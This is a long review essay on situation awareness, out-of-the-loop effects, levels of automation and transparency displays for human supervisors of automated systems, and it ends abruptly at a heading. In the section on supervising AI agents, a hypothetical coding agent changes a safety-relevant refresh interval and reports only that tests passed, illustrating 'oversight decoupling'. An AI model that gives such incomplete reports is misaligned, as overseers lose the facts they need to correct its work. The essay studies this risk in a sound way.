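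At the port, researchers who took this view would study how information moves between the maintenance office, the work sheet, the map and the operator. They would not expect everyone to know the same things. The mechanic needs to know about the refrigeration unit, and the operator needs to know about the mechanic. If that information didn't reach her, they would look for where it stopped before looking for a fault in her thinking. *Broken components versus broken systems* (2015) uses this idea to answer Dekker. It argues that systems, rather than people, lose situation awareness, and that he had tacitly adopted one approach to awareness, which focuses on faulty individuals.

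Flach goes further in *Situation Awareness: Context Matters!* (2015), arguing against treating the mind and the situation as two separate systems. He says researchers should study thinking as a way of adapting to what a situation demands, and that they cannot tell whether someone's awareness is good by looking only at what is in that person's head.

Endsley replied in *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015) that her critics had misunderstood her model. For example, she said people need not go through its three levels in order, because what they already understand can guide where they look, as it did on the Vincennes. She also denied that the model is "strictly in the head". Some critics were unconvinced and pointed out that her diagram shows the environment as little more than an arrow leading to a box marked "SA".

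Much of this disagreement is about what to study. The distributed view is better for finding out why a fact did not reach the person deciding, as in Minab. It is less useful for deciding whether a particular person was in control. Calling the whole port "aware" because its maintenance office knew about the mechanic would hide the operator's ignorance. The distributed view is also supported by less data, because researchers have mostly modelled the awareness of whole systems and have few tools for measuring it directly. Moens and colleagues list little beyond self-ratings and indirect measures such as eye tracking.

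*Conditioning team cognition* (2020), a meta-analysis of knowledge in teams, found that this knowledge correlated with team performance at about 0.35 in teams whose members worked in different places or at different times, or had similar authority. The researchers concluded that it matters most when a team has few other conditions helping it perform well. A locked gate at the port is one such condition, which suggests that an individual operator's awareness matters more without it.

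### Performing well without control

Operators can also perform well without being aware of the situation or making an informed choice. An operator at the gate who stops every truck will never let one hit a mechanic. Similarly, a person who fires a weapon whenever a bulb lights up would have a perfect record if the bulb lit only for lawful targets.

Situation awareness is therefore a precondition for informed choice, although "precondition" is too strong a word for its link to performance. The claim about informed choice is true by definition, so no correlation across operators can refute it.

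Comparing trials with a dummy in the lane to trials with an empty lane would test this kind of control directly. Many studies instead compare a total awareness score with a total performance score, which can hide whether operators responded to the fact that mattered most.

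## What happens to the operator's understanding when the machine does the work?

People who watch a machine do a task often understand the situation less well than people who do the task themselves. They also tend to intervene later or less effectively when something goes wrong. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. It is a difficulty for human control because organisations need supervisors most when the machine fails, and supervising seems to leave people less ready to step in.

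If the port operator drove the truck by remote control, she would have to look down each lane to steer into it. When the truck drives itself, looking down the lane becomes an extra task, which she could skip for weeks without any visible consequence.

### Why watching is worse than doing

Part of the problem is inattention. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, describe monitoring as waiting for a critical event while scanning many indicators. Operators who monitor have little to do, yet they often have too much to watch, and after a long spell they may miss the event.

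As automation becomes more reliable, operators pay less attention to it and become less able to take over. Endsley calls this the "automation conundrum" in *Situation awareness and the future of automation*. For example, suppose an operator supervises 200 truck moves per shift, someone is in the lane on 10% of moves, and the truck stops by itself for 99% of those people. The operator's check then matters once in 1,000 moves, or once every five shifts. If engineers raise the truck's success rate to 99.9%, her check matters once every 50 shifts.

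Reliable machines also encourage overtrust, which researchers call complacency. In 1987 the crew of a Northwest Airlines jet took off from Detroit without extending the flaps and slats, which give the wing extra lift at low speed. The automatic warning that should have sounded had failed, and the crew had not checked the settings themselves. Only one person aboard survived. The crew relied on the absence of a warning, much as the operators at Three Mile Island relied on an unlit lamp.

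Automation can also hide a problem by correcting for it. In the 1980s an engine on a Boeing 747 over the Pacific gradually lost power. The autopilot kept compensating, so the pilots did not realise how much correction the plane needed. If they had been flying by hand, they would have felt the controls getting heavier. When the autopilot could no longer compensate, the plane stalled and fell thousands of feet before the pilots regained control.

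Even an attentive and sceptical operator can lose understanding, because judging a decision takes less thought than making one. If the port operator planned a truck's route herself, she would have to work out which lanes were blocked and why, but to approve a route she only has to find it plausible. Researchers call this passive processing. She may have seen every relevant fact on her screen without putting them together, so watching the screen more closely would not necessarily help.

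Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, tested these explanations with a navigation task. People made decisions with help from an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's reasoning, and kept different amounts of control. After the system failed, they took longer to decide on their own, and the delays were associated with low situation awareness. The amount of control people had kept strongly affected how much awareness they lost. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the shift to passive processing was the most likely cause.

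Operators may be slow to intervene even when they understand the situation. Kaber and Endsley point out that people who rarely control a process by hand also forget how to do it. A pilot may understand exactly what is wrong and still be out of practice at flying the plane. Accidents after years of automated flying can involve both low awareness and faded skills, while a laboratory experiment leaves less time for skills to fade.

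### How much of the task should the machine do?

If people understand more when they keep some control, designers could give the machine only part of the task. Kaber and Endsley divide a task into monitoring the situation, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. They assign each of these to the human, the computer or both, which gives ten levels of automation. The table shows five of them.

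| Level | Monitoring | Generating options | Selecting | Carrying out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Human | Human | Human | Human |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Human | Human | Computer |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Human | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

The port operator works at about level 9. At level 3 she would choose each route herself and the truck would drive it.

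Kaber and Endsley tested all ten levels with 30 university students. Coloured boxes moved across a screen towards a deadline at its centre. Students received rewards for eliminating boxes in time and penalties for boxes that reached the deadline. Nobody could eliminate every box, so the students needed a strategy. Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation cut out three times at random, and the student worked by hand for a minute each time. In the other two, the researchers froze the simulation three times to ask SAGAT questions.

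Students dealt with the most boxes when they chose what to do and the computer helped carry it out. They dealt with fewer when the computer also helped generate strategies, perhaps because considering its suggestions was extra work. It made no significant difference whether the human or the computer made the final selection. Students let the most boxes reach the deadline when they had no automation.

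These results support automating the physical work before the thinking, at least in this task, but they do not show that more automation reduces awareness. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber describe intermediate levels of automation as a way to improve people's awareness by keeping them involved. When other researchers later ranked the experiment's results by amount of automation, awareness tended to increase with automation.

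### The higher the tree, the harder it falls

Christopher Wickens, Linda Onnasch and their colleagues predict that more automation improves performance while the automation works, but worsens it when the automation fails. They call this trade-off the "lumberjack effect", after the saying that taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), they give the example of a system that helps surgeons navigate during an operation. A more automated version should make surgeons faster and more accurate when it works, but leave them in more trouble when it breaks down.

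The team had tested this in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. "Degree of automation" (DOA) meant how much the machine did, and it was higher if the machine chose actions as well as analysing information. The experiments measured performance in different ways, from the time taken to find a fault to the accuracy of a decision. The researchers therefore ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and by result, then calculated how well the two rankings matched. A score of 1 means the outcome always rose with automation, and −1 means it always fell.

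| Outcome | Experiments | Average match with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

All four averages go in the direction the team predicted, but they measure how consistent the effects were, not how large. An experiment in which failures delayed people by half a second could score −1, the same as one in which failures delayed them by half a minute, if both differences were statistically significant. The results also differed between experiments. Performance after a breakdown got worse with more automation in five of the nine, improved in one and hardly changed in the other three.

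The finding on awareness is weaker than it looks because the researchers counted certain mistakes as evidence alongside SAGAT scores. One such mistake was following the automation's bad advice without noticing the error. A person who does this may have understood the situation but misjudged the machine, so counting it as evidence about awareness risks the circularity that Dekker criticized in accident investigations.

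Another result has attracted attention because it suggests how far designers should automate. The trade-off seemed much sharper when automation chose actions as well as analysing information, which would favour a port system that marks occupied lanes over one that also picks the route. In the experiments where automation chose actions, the average for performance after a breakdown was −0.90, but only two of the six measured such performance, and members of the meta-analysis team had run both. Two experiments cannot establish that the difference is real, though it is plausible because people who choose an action have to think about the situation.

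The trade-off also doesn't mean that an organisation should automate less. Suppose a more automated truck gains the port 1 extra point on every move when it works, but loses 100 extra points each time it fails, because the operator is slower to step in. The port gains on average if the truck fails on fewer than 1 move in 101. Buying the truck could then be sensible even though the operator would have less control, because the average measures results, not whether anyone could have changed them.

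### Do licensed operators show the same trade-off?

Most of the people in these experiments were students with a few hours' practice. Greg Jamieson, of the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, doubt that the results apply to professionals. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they point out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. This table gives the effects of more automation in those four experiments. A dash means the meta-analysis had no figure.

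| Participants | Performance while it worked | Performance after a breakdown | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military personnel routing drones, outside their own expertise | Worse | – | No effect |
| Military personnel doing an imagined future task | No effect | – | No effect |
| Air traffic controllers | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Airline pilots | Better | – | – |

Jamieson and Skraaning see little support for the lumberjack effect in the table. But three of the four cells for performance after a breakdown are empty, so the table is also poor evidence against the effect. Sarter and Schroeder's 2001 study tested airline pilots in a full simulator with complex scenarios. The meta-analysis team cited it as an example of the trade-off, although it contributed no figure for breakdowns.

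Jamieson and Skraaning reanalysed four older studies of nuclear control rooms, which they describe in the slides *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018). In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to 50% power, while operators stood by to help when systems failed. The researchers looked for moments when operators had fallen out of the loop, using awareness scores, performance, interviews and a button that an expert observer pressed. They found 17 probable cases, and 127 in which the operators seemed to be in the loop. After experts examined the 17 probable cases, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance was absent. However, the study varied the displays, staffing and difficulty but not the amount of automation, so it could not show whether operators would have done better with less automation.

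In a 1998 study, two process experts and a nuclear engineer classified six realistic scenarios by their level of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce the classification by counting the automatic devices and measuring how long each was active. They could get almost any classification, depending on which devices they counted and how. The level of automation is obvious for a student's box-sorting program, but a nuclear plant may not have a single level, because it has thousands of controllers, interlocks and programs, some working while others are off.

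The other two studies examined computerised procedures, which guide operators through a task and can carry out some of the steps. In the first, more automation made routine work more efficient but had no significant effect on awareness, workload or performance after a failure. According to one slide, the participants were mostly engineers, who worked alone and did not have to use the system, but a summary table in the same slides lists them as licensed operators. The statistics also suggest a very small sample, so the lack of a significant effect is only weak evidence that automation made no difference.

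Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, report a study in which licensed crews worked through realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator, with four degrees of automation from manual upwards. The crews' situation awareness increased with more automation, contrary to the lumberjack prediction that it would fall. Their workload and handling of failures did not change significantly.

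Wickens and colleagues reply that the experiment tested the wrong kind of failure. The lumberjack effect is about what happens when the automation itself breaks down or gives bad advice. In the experiment, the crews used the computerised procedures to test the plant's pressure relief system, and a valve did not close. That was a fault in the plant, like the one at Three Mile Island, and the procedure system kept working. Wickens and colleagues would not expect a working assistant to make people worse at finding a fault, and think it might even help.

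They also dispute the measure of awareness. The crews had to judge how important various readings were at that moment. An operator may know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open, which she must know to decide what to do. Jamieson and Skraaning defend the measure in their slides, saying that it responded to differences between scenarios and worked well in another experiment. This suggests that it measures something real, but does not answer the objection, since operators' sense of what is important could also vary between scenarios.

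The crews' own ratings complicate the result further, because crews reported more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation, as the lumberjack effect predicts. Wickens and colleagues think these ratings deserve more weight than Jamieson and Skraaning gave them. The ratings are not conclusive, since people usually judge their own awareness poorly, but it is odd that crews who scored higher on awareness also felt less in touch with the work. The study also had only eight crews per condition, too few to rule out a moderate decline in how they handled failures, and it did not measure routine performance, which is one side of the trade-off.

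The two sides' findings are more compatible than their argument suggests. People seem to cope worse when automation they depend on fails, and this may be true of some professionals as well as students. Sarter and Schroeder's airline pilots did worse with more automation when it failed, although the air traffic controllers did not. Professionals may still cope well with a fault elsewhere while their automation is working. The port operator needs to handle both kinds of problem. She may notice a mechanic sooner if the truck's software leaves her free to watch the yard, yet react badly when the truck's obstacle sensor fails. Researchers could test this trade-off more directly in nuclear crews by repeating the 2020 experiment and making the procedure system itself fail.

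Jamieson and Skraaning's broader criticism is harder to answer: even if the trade-off is real, designers can't use it unless they can tell which of two complex systems is more automated. Jamieson and Skraaning report that several airlines began with rigid definitions of automation levels and gave them up after using them, because pilots switch autopilots, automatic throttles and other features on and off in combinations that can't be ranked from least to most automated. An airline can still ask which decisions its pilots make themselves, without combining the answers into a single level.

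### How quickly can an operator rebuild a lost picture?

An operator who has lost track of a situation can recover if the machine gives enough warning, and how much she needs depends on what she has to find out. When an automated car hands control back, the driver can see where the nearest cars are in a single look. To judge their speeds she has to see them move, which takes a longer look or a second one. She can put her hands on the wheel long before she knows whether it is safe to change lanes, so a test that times only how fast drivers grab the wheel will make them seem ready before they are.

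*Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) reviews 12 articles on overseeing automated systems. It cites an earlier review's figure of about 27 seconds for a person to recover from another task before taking over a vehicle. At 30 metres per second, about motorway speed, a car travels 810 metres in that time. The port operator had ten seconds to save the mechanic, so by that figure she would have needed to be paying attention already. The figure should not serve as a standard takeover time, because it describes recovery from a distraction and because an empty road takes less time to understand than a busy junction.

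How much understanding a driver has to rebuild when she takes over also depends on what she was doing before. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, set out to combine the research on partially automated cars because earlier studies disagreed. Some found that drivers looked away from the road much more with the automation on. Some found that drivers' mental workload moved away from a healthy level, while others found little difference from ordinary driving. A driver with spare attention may use it to watch the traffic or to read messages, so the same car could leave one driver better informed than before and another much worse informed.

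Remote operators often start without an understanding of the system's situation and have to build one. Saghafian and colleagues review research on autonomous ships, in which an operator on shore monitors the vessel's condition and the surrounding traffic, and steps in when necessary. The operator has only sensor data, while a captain on the bridge can look out of the window and feel the ship roll. Even an attentive operator can therefore miss something a captain would notice. According to a 2018 study in the review, remote operators have more difficulty forming an accurate understanding of the situation and choosing the safest action.

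The same study found that experienced operators did better, especially when several alarms sounded at once. Their mental model of how ships behave helped them decide what to deal with first, and they were better at avoiding unnecessary interventions. The first shore control centres can hire people who have spent years at sea, but later ones may not be able to if ships no longer carry crews.

The time an operator needs to regain an understanding of the situation also limits how many machines she can supervise. Suppose the port replaces its operator's single truck with 20, each of which stops and requests help once an hour at a random moment. If she needs a minute to understand and solve each problem, she will be busy for 20 minutes of every hour, and about one request in three will arrive while she is dealing with another. A stopped truck can usually wait, but she must respond immediately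 if a moving truck has failed to detect a danger. Adding trucks also leaves her less time to watch each one between requests, so she is likely to know less about each problem when she starts on it.

### What do supervisors of AI agents lose track of?

AI agents carry out tasks with many steps, such as writing and running code or operating a computer. *The Impact of AI Execution Autonomy on User Task Performance* notes that in many digital workflows, AI has gone from recommending actions to carrying them out. An agent's supervisor can therefore be as far out of the loop as the port operator. The agent can also change its plan while it works, a problem for the supervisor that most of the older experiments did not include.

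Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, argue that a person can share an accurate understanding of a task's current state with an AI agent and still lose control of how the agent is doing it. They call this "oversight decoupling" and argue that it undermines the common assumption that team members stay coordinated by sharing an understanding of the situation and correcting it as they go.

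Suppose an engineer at the port asks a coding agent to speed up the software that tells trucks which lanes are closed. The agent proposes storing a copy of the lane list and refreshing it every second, and she approves. While testing the change, the agent finds that refreshing so often slows the system down, so it lengthens the interval to ten minutes. In its final summary, it reports only that the system is faster and that all tests passed. The engineer correctly believes both statements, but she does not know that a truck may now enter a lane up to ten minutes after somebody has closed it.

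The engineer would get every answer right on a quiz based on the summary, but the summary leaves out the changed interval, the fact she would have needed to stop the work.

Lou and colleagues identify three kinds of uncertainty that make such cases more likely. An agent's sequence of actions is open-ended, since it can add steps, use new tools or hand subtasks to other systems. Its explanations may be fluent without being well founded, and people tend to treat fluency as a sign of competence. The agent can also change between tasks because a developer has updated the model, altered its instructions or given it access to more tools. An engineer's experience with an agent last month may therefore be out of date, whereas a nuclear operator can spend years learning how one plant behaves.

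They also question whether working together for longer corrects misunderstandings. An agent may revise its plan faster than a person can follow, and later steps build on earlier ones. If the engineer misunderstands the second step, she may judge the next twenty by whether they fit that misunderstanding. Each step can look reasonable while the work drifts away from what she wanted. She and the agent may agree quickly and often, but that would be little evidence that the work is still on course.

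Part of this argument depends on what "shared awareness" means. Endsley's definition includes projection, which is anticipating what will happen next. An engineer who doesn't know that trucks will receive closures late has not projected correctly, so by that definition she and the agent never shared awareness. Lou and colleagues partly accept this, since they propose measuring whether people and agents expect the same future and give the same weight to competing goals. Their claim is most convincing as a warning about tests that check only whether a supervisor knows the current state of a task.

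The argument is also conceptual. Lou and colleagues present no experiment showing how often supervisors lose control in this way, and much of their case consists of questions for future research, such as how to measure a person's understanding of an agent's unfinished work. The danger is credible because the older experiments show that people can lose track of much simpler machines, but they do not show how large it is. A coding agent also leaves a record of every change, which an engineer can read at her own pace, whereas the pilots of the 747 had no such chance to catch up.

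Lou and colleagues recommend giving authority to agents in stages. An agent would need new approval before it went beyond the original task, committed resources irreversibly, or passed work to other tools or systems. This would let supervisors concentrate on fewer decisions. An engineer who gets 100 approval requests an hour has at most 36 seconds for each, but with only five she has up to 12 minutes, which may be enough to work out what the agent is doing and why.

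None of those three rules would clearly have caught the lane closures. Changing the refresh interval was part of the original task, was easy to reverse and did not involve another system. The port could also require the agent to ask again whenever it departs from an approved plan. But an agent that revises its plan dozens of times an hour would then send the engineer dozens of requests, most of them trivial, and she would again spend less than a minute or two on each.

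## How do designers decide what to show, and do better displays help?

More time to judge a machine's decision helps an operator only if she can see the facts she needs. Designers can identify those facts through goal-directed task analysis, which starts with the operator's job rather than the data that the sensors already produce. As Endsley explains in *Determining SA Requirements*, an analyst works out which goals the operator has to achieve, which decisions those goals involve, and what information each decision requires.

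Haffaci, Massicotte and Doyon-Poulin (2021), in *Goal-Directed Task Analysis for Situation Awareness Requirements During Ship Docking*, applied the method to a difficult manoeuvre on Canada's Saint Lawrence River. One wharf at Trois-Rivières lies at right angles to the river, so a ship must turn 90 degrees to enter the dock. The researchers interviewed eight pilots, with an average of 14 years' experience, for one to two hours each. The pilots watched a video of the docking and explained their decisions. From the interviews, the researchers identified eight main goals, 50 smaller goals and decisions, and 116 pieces of information that a pilot needs.

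| Level | Items | Examples for the turn into the dock |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 80 | Wind, current, engine power, the ship's position and speed |
| Comprehension | 26 | How far wind and current will make the ship drift, and the gap between its actual and desired speed |
| Projection | 10 | Where the ship will be at the turn, and how fast it will be moving |

Even if a screen showed all 80 items in the first row, the pilot would still have to work out the other 36. The pilots docked in two different ways when coming downstream but needed much the same information for both, so one display could probably serve for either.

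Interviews have limits. The pilots relied on memory, and people find it hard to describe what they do automatically. The pandemic prevented the researchers from watching the pilots work. All eight were also highly experienced, and a newer pilot might need facts that they know by heart. Koen van de Merwe both observed and interviewed 11 navigators for *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, a thesis on ships that avoid collisions by themselves, and then developed displays in workshops with five.

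The first step is to name the overseer's goals, which are not always obvious. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), groups of psychologists and computer scientists oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. They had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. When they later designed their own interfaces, one of their four main requirements was a clear understanding of their role and tasks. An overseer who has to catch unfairly awarded points needs a different screen from one who has to settle borderline cases.

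### From a decision to a limit on error

In an invented example, an operator on shore supervises a cargo ship that steers itself. One of his goals is to prevent collisions, so when another vessel approaches he has to decide whether to override the ship's planned course. The designer learns from the analysis that the operator needs to know the other vessel's position, but not yet how accurate or recent that information must be.

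Suppose the ship and a fishing boat are closing at 20 knots, or about 10.3 metres per second. The operator needs 90 seconds to understand the alert and choose a manoeuvre, and the ship needs another 120 seconds to get out of the way. In those 210 seconds, the distance between the vessels shrinks by

10.3 × 210 ≈ 2,160 m,

so the alert must come when they are about 2.2 km apart, with no margin for anything else to go wrong. If the boat's position on the screen is 30 seconds old, the vessels are already about 310 m closer than they appear. The alert then has to come when the screen shows a distance of about 2.5 km.

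The designer can also start from the radar's range and calculate how much display delay is acceptable. If the radar can't reliably detect a small boat beyond 2.5 km, the operator and the ship have at most 243 seconds. They need 210, which leaves 33 seconds for the data to get from the radar to the screen. Underestimating the closing speed reduces that margin. If the vessels are actually closing at 22 knots, they cover the 2.5 km in 221 seconds, and only 11 seconds remain.

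Other facts have other limits, because they serve other decisions.

| Decision | What the operator needs to know | How old it can be |
|---|---|---|
| Will the vessels pass too close? | The boat's position, course and speed | About 30 seconds |
| Which vessel has to give way? | What kind of vessel it is, and whether it is fishing | A few minutes |
| Is there room to turn? | Where other traffic is | About 30 seconds |
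| Is the water deep enough to turn? | Where the charted rocks are | Months |

A screen could meet every limit in the table and still leave the operator to do arithmetic, as the altitude readouts on the Vincennes did. The designer could have it calculate how close the vessels will pass and when, and draw both at their closest point. A second drawing could show the result of turning now, and a third the result of waiting another minute. If this cut the operator's decision time from 90 seconds to 60, it would save as much time as receiving the radar data 30 seconds sooner.

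The last step is to test the display in a simulator, for instance with SAGAT queries taken from the list of information needs. Some trials should include faults, such as a boat whose position stops updating, a fishing boat labeled as a cargo ship, and a boat that the radar misses. Testers would check whether the operator notices the fault and whether he turns the ship in time. The missed boat has no symbol on the screen, but the operator could still be cautious if the screen shaded the areas that the radar covers poorly. This trial therefore tests whether the display distinguishes an empty sea from one that no sensor has searched.

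### How should a display show doubt?

A boat's symbol on a chart looks equally certain whether its position is two seconds old or two minutes old. If the designer prints the age next to the symbol, the operator still has to work out how far the boat might have moved. A circle that grows with time shows him that distance. If the boat can travel at up to 10 knots, the circle has a radius of about 150 m after 30 seconds and 620 m after two minutes. He can see at a glance whether the boat might already be in the ship's path.

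Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, reviewed research for the US Army Research Laboratory on how to show uncertainty and found no method that was clearly best. They suggest considering ranges instead of single probabilities, because people misjudge probabilities, especially extreme ones. A rise from 95% to 99% looks slight, but the odds rise from 19:1 to 99:1. They also prefer graphics to numbers when an operator has to compare uncertainties.

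In one experiment they describe, on automated air traffic control, colours and symbols marking the limits of the uncertainty worked better than a single probability, with or without an explanation of the software's logic. Adding the aircraft's projected path did not significantly improve accuracy further.

Chen and colleagues also advise military designers to show the chance of success instead of the chance of failure, because people tend to take bigger risks when a choice is framed as avoiding a loss. This advice is more doubtful outside its original setting. On the ship, the display would show the operator a 95% chance of passing safely instead of a 5% chance of a collision, which could easily reassure someone who ought to act. Either version will influence the decision, but showing both would at least weaken the influence.

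Colour can summarise how far to trust a source. Chen and colleagues describe a study in which green marked fully reliable information, yellow partly reliable and red poor, based on the information's age and conditions affecting the sensors. When the work was demanding, people who had these colours along with a decision aid kept up their performance better than people who had only the aid. But a red mark doesn't show whether the data are old or fog is affecting the sensor, and asking for an update would fix only the first problem. A symbol can also show too much. Chen and colleagues discuss an icon that used panels and colours to show five kinds of evidence about trust, and they warn that people would need a long time to learn the many combinations and might confuse similar ones.

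A display should show where information came from as well as how old it is. The fishing boat may appear on the ship's radar and also broadcast its own position by radio. If both place it in the same spot, the operator has good reason to believe them, because the two methods fail in different ways. A display that merges them into one symbol hides whether they agree. A display also shouldn't show the same radio broadcast on two panels as though it were two observations.

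### Does it help to show the machine's reasons?

A self-steering ship makes its own plan, and the operator has to judge that plan too. Transparency means displaying what a system is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen. Chen and colleagues' Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model divides transparency into three levels based on Endsley's.

| Level | What the display adds | On the shore operator's screen |
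|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system's state, goals and planned actions | The ship will turn 20 degrees to the right |
| 2 | Its reasons and the constraints it considered | The turn avoids the fishing boat and keeps clear of shallow water |
| 3 | Predicted results, with their uncertainty | The vessels will pass 800 to 1,200 m apart |

Unlike Endsley's levels, these levels need not build on each other. An operator in a hurry might do well enough with the plan and its predicted result, without the reasons.

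Most of this information is about the machine, so it mainly improves system understanding. It can also improve situation awareness, because the reason for an action often includes a fact about the surroundings. An operator who reads that the ship is avoiding shallow water learns where the shallow water is. An operator who would otherwise see only an unusually wide turn can learn that the software is avoiding an area that reopened to traffic last week, and tell it to ignore that constraint.

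*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado et al., 2016) tested all three levels on people directing several kinds of unmanned vehicle. For each mission, the software recommended one plan and offered a second. Each participant completed eight missions with the plans alone, eight with reasons added, and eight with predictions and uncertainty as well. The software's first choice was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intentions, so anyone who always accepted it would have been right 62.5% of the time.

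Performance improved as the display showed more, and neither workload nor response time increased. The review *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) adds that the student participants were best at accepting correct plans and rejecting wrong ones when they had the fullest display. This is stronger evidence that the display helped than the rise in trust, since more trust is not always a good sign. Chen and colleagues had pointed out that showing people more about an unreliable system should make them trust it less.

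The review also covers a replication by Stowers and colleagues, who separated the predictions from the uncertainty. Performance was again highest with the fullest display and workload did not rise, but this time people took significantly longer to respond. An earlier study by Helldin and colleagues found that showing people how accurate and how uncertain the sensors were helped them classify targets correctly, but made them slower and added to their workload.

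In another experiment in the same review, people watched a simulated area for threats while monitoring a robot that carried supplies for an infantry squad. They understood the robot's reasons and predicted its next state better when its display included predictions, though the effect was modest, explaining about 6 or 7% of the variation in scores. Showing the robot's uncertainty as well brought no further benefit.

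### The time it takes to read an explanation

Professional navigators showed a similar mix of gains and delays. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) asked 34 of them to interpret a system that avoids collisions and groundings, in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Task Performance*. The navigators worked through 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex, with four versions of the display that differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and inputs.

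Greater transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without adding to their workload. Complex traffic generally made the situation harder to understand, but transparency cancelled this effect at the level of comprehension. However, the navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions and plans when the display included its reasoning. Van de Merwe and colleagues warn developers to be careful with transparency when time is short.

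The ship calculation helps weigh that warning. For every extra 10 seconds the operator spends reading, the alert has to come about 100 m farther out. If the radar reaches 2.5 km and the data are 30 seconds old, he has three seconds to spare, so reading even a short explanation would make him too late. If the radar reaches 5 km, he has more than four minutes to spare, enough to read the reasons easily. A designer could therefore show the plan and its predicted result immediately, and let the operator open the reasons if there is time.

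### Why more data can leave people knowing less

In two experiments that the 2018 review describes, people guided a convoy of robotic vehicles while doing several other tasks. A program called RoboLeader suggested route changes, and its messages came in three versions. The first gave only the suggestion. The second added a reason, such as dense fog ahead. The third also gave the age of that information, such as one hour.

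In the first experiment, participants knew about their original route but had no information about the alternative. Seeing RoboLeader's reason for a suggestion made them less likely to accept bad suggestions passively, and they chose better routes. Participants who also saw the age of the report did about as badly as those who saw no reason, and these two groups reported the most trust in RoboLeader.

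This result weakens the case for showing the age of data. Participants probably didn't know what to do with it. Fog reported an hour ago might have cleared or thickened, and a busy person may find it easier to go along with the program than to work out which. The age of a boat's position is more useful because a designer can convert it into how far the boat could have moved since. When the age can't be converted like this, it might be better to mark the report as needing a check and give the operator a way to check it.

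The second experiment gave people information about both routes, so they could compare the routes themselves and had less need of an explanation. RoboLeader's reasons brought little benefit, and seemed to harm the performance of people who had described themselves as prone to complacency.

The clearest evidence against transparency comes from *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025). The study tested 24 US Army aviators, who averaged about 2,600 flight hours, on a simple simulation with four simultaneous tasks: watching warning lights, answering radio calls, keeping a moving circle on a target and managing fuel. Software took over a task when it calculated that the workload was too high. In some sessions the aviators saw the software's state and the reasons for its actions, and in others they saw much less.

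The fuller display increased workload and worsened the aviators' comprehension and projection, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Both effects were large. The way the software took over had an even larger effect on comprehension, which was better when aviators had to agree to each handover than when the software imposed it. Vogl and colleagues recommend hiding the explanations by default and making them available on request or in selected phases of a flight.

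The aviators may have differed from van de Merwe's navigators partly because the navigators' task was to interpret the display, whereas the aviators had four other things to look at. That can't be the whole explanation, because the people who tracked the supply robot also had a second task and reported no extra workload. The aviators' panel also described the automation and gave no new information about the lights, the fuel or the radio calls, so reading why the software took over the fuel pumps, for example, took attention away from the fuel.

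*Human Performance Benefits of the Automation Transparency Design Principle* reports mixed results from three experiments with licensed crews in full nuclear control room simulators. In the first two, the displays showed the workings of automation attached to individual parts of the plant, such as controllers and protective devices, and the crews benefited. The third experiment, in which automation carried out plant procedures and had its own separate displays, did not show the same pattern. A controller's status next to the equipment it controls may be easier to use than an account of the automation on another screen, but the experiments differed in too many other ways to isolate the cause.

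In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Puscas (2022) concludes that dashboards explaining a weapon's AI can help with trust and comprehension, but that they also complicate the operator's interaction with the weapon, which can weaken human control. The National Academies recommend tailoring each display to one role's needs, with filters that let people see information for other roles when they want it.

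### Showing the place instead of the machine

Designers can also tell people more about the situation instead of explaining the machine's reasoning. Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh tested this in *Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making* (2022). They recruited 90 people online to play the commander of a spacecraft about to land a probe on Mars. Everyone saw six charts of the planned landing and decided whether to go ahead, then saw the AI system's advice and made a final decision. Two thirds of them first received information about dust storms near the landing site, the positions of navigation satellites and the angle at which the probe would enter the atmosphere. Half of this group also had to answer questions about what they had seen.

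Before seeing the AI system's advice, people who knew nothing about the conditions typically gave answers that matched it 60 to 85% of the time, compared with 80 to 95% for the informed groups. After people saw the advice, agreement averaged about 90% regardless of what they knew, because the uninformed changed their minds more often. A person who copied the system's answer could therefore approve a landing as successfully as someone who had judged the conditions.

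The AI system was always right, so people could have earned a perfect score by copying it every time. The experiment therefore can't show whether informed people would have rejected bad advice. It does show that a few facts about the surroundings can be enough to lead people to the right decision, without any explanation of how the software works. The obvious next experiment is to make the software wrong in some trials and record who still follows its advice.

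### Displays that a language model writes

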